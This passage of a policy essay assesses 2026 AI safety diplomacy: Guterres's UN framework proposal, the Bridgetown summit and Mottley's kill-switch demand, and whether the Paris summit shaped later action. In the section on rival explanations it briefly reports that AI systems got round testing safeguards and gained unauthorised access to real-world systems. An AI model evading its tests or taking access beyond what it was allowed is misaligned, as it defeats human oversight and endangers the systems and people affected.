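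Guterres used the occasion to ask for a multilateral framework to manage AI's risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country implement them. Accounts differ on how much he asked for. UN News quotes him calling on states to "begin discussions", while Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to develop the framework within a year. The headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives the same deadline. A year is very little time for the UN, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

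The next day he told the Security Council that the dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted states to use these existing bodies to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of checking risks. If they do, a body that developing countries joined partly for help with skills and computing power will have produced rules on catastrophic risk, and the case for breadth will be much stronger. So far this is only a proposal, and he cannot make anyone adopt it.

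Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. No organiser of the Paris summit had made this argument. She agreed when asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, and wanted it to be a condition of the sale. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and little bargaining power with a frontier laboratory, but a hundred small countries would have more if they all wrote this clause into their contracts. This is probably the most realistic way for states without an AI developer of their own to influence one.

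Participants in Bridgetown also backed an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and proposed regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. As Xinhua describes the proposals, access to the computing power would not depend on safety practice. Participants thus supported both parts of the bargain that Anderljung had suggested before the Paris summit, but still did not link them.

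Barbados had signed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Paris Statement, but one of its ministers had been the main speaker at an official side event in Paris. Contacts made there may have helped bring about the Bridgetown summit. It is at least as likely that Mottley, already known for campaigning for poor countries in climate finance, took up AI on her own initiative.

### Would it have happened without Paris?

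AI's rapid progress is the strongest rival explanation for the activity of autumn 2026. The September call came two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and its signatories said they were acting because AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reports that by mid-September even AI companies were calling for a slower pace. Guterres warned of a "race to the bottom on AI safety" in a speech covered by Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

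At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Because the comparison goes back to 2017, it mostly reflects how important AI has become and cannot show what any one summit contributed.

If frightening incidents drove the revival, safety diplomacy should have been quiet before July 2026 and busy afterwards. If Paris had built up support gradually, some of it should have appeared earlier, for instance in New Delhi, and the countries that Paris brought in should have been prominent. The timing fits the incidents much better, as does Chesterman's view that institutions change after a crisis. Among the newcomers, Finland and Norway were very prominent, but most of the others were not. There is still no good way to rule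 out that a wider base of support made governments quicker to respond when the crisis came.

American policy explains much of what critics blame on the summit, and no choice of agenda in Paris was likely to change that policy. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Trump gathered leading executives in September 2026 to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. It also reports that figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX wanted a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. Washington's attitude may also have encouraged Finland, Norway, Canada and France to act without it.

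UN members had agreed on the panel and the dialogue before the Paris summit. The Paris signatories' support may have helped a little when negotiators settled the details, but it is hard to imagine the General Assembly dropping the plan if the summit had covered only frontier AI.

China's AI diplomacy did not depend on Paris either. In July 2024 it had sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution, backed by more than 140 states, on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Both fit its long-standing wish to lead developing countries and to strengthen forums where the United States has less influence. China signed the broad texts in Paris and New Delhi. It did not sign the Paris Call, or the September call at its launch, so its signature at the Paris summit, the most celebrated one there, has not yet led to support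 for a text on controlling frontier models.

No one can know what a narrower Paris summit would have achieved. Governments meeting in February 2025 might have taken up the Seoul ministers' plan and agreed on a first list of thresholds for severe risk, without the Americans. The Paris Call shows that a French president could produce a text on frontier AI without the US government's signature and still get OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to sign. If he had done so 21 months earlier, governments might have had common tests and an alert system in place before the incidents of July 2026.

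The most serious form of the complaint about lost momentum is that the summits left a specific task unfinished. Ministers in Seoul made a plan for thresholds in May 2024. By September 2026, the summits had not agreed on what the thresholds were, and the leaders behind the Finnish and Norwegian call were still asking UN members to explore an institution that could act when systems cross them. AI systems became far more capable during those 28 months, and broad support is worth less if it comes only after the most dangerous period has begun.

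A narrow agenda might also have achieved little. France did not believe in loss of control at the time, and no incident had been dramatic enough to change its mind. A reluctant host could have offered platitudes about frontier AI as easily as it offered them about inclusion. The United States might have stayed away altogether, and the series could have ended in Paris if it had dealt only with a subject the new administration disliked.

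The defenders' best argument is therefore that the trade-fair atmosphere critics disliked may have kept the summits going, because countries want to host them partly for the investment and prestige they bring. Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates the one after that. Later summits can return to frontier AI, and both future hosts signed the Bletchley Declaration.

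Nobody had used that opportunity by December 2026. The Finnish and Norwegian leaders, the French presidency, Barbados and the UN all launched their work on catastrophic risk outside the summit series.
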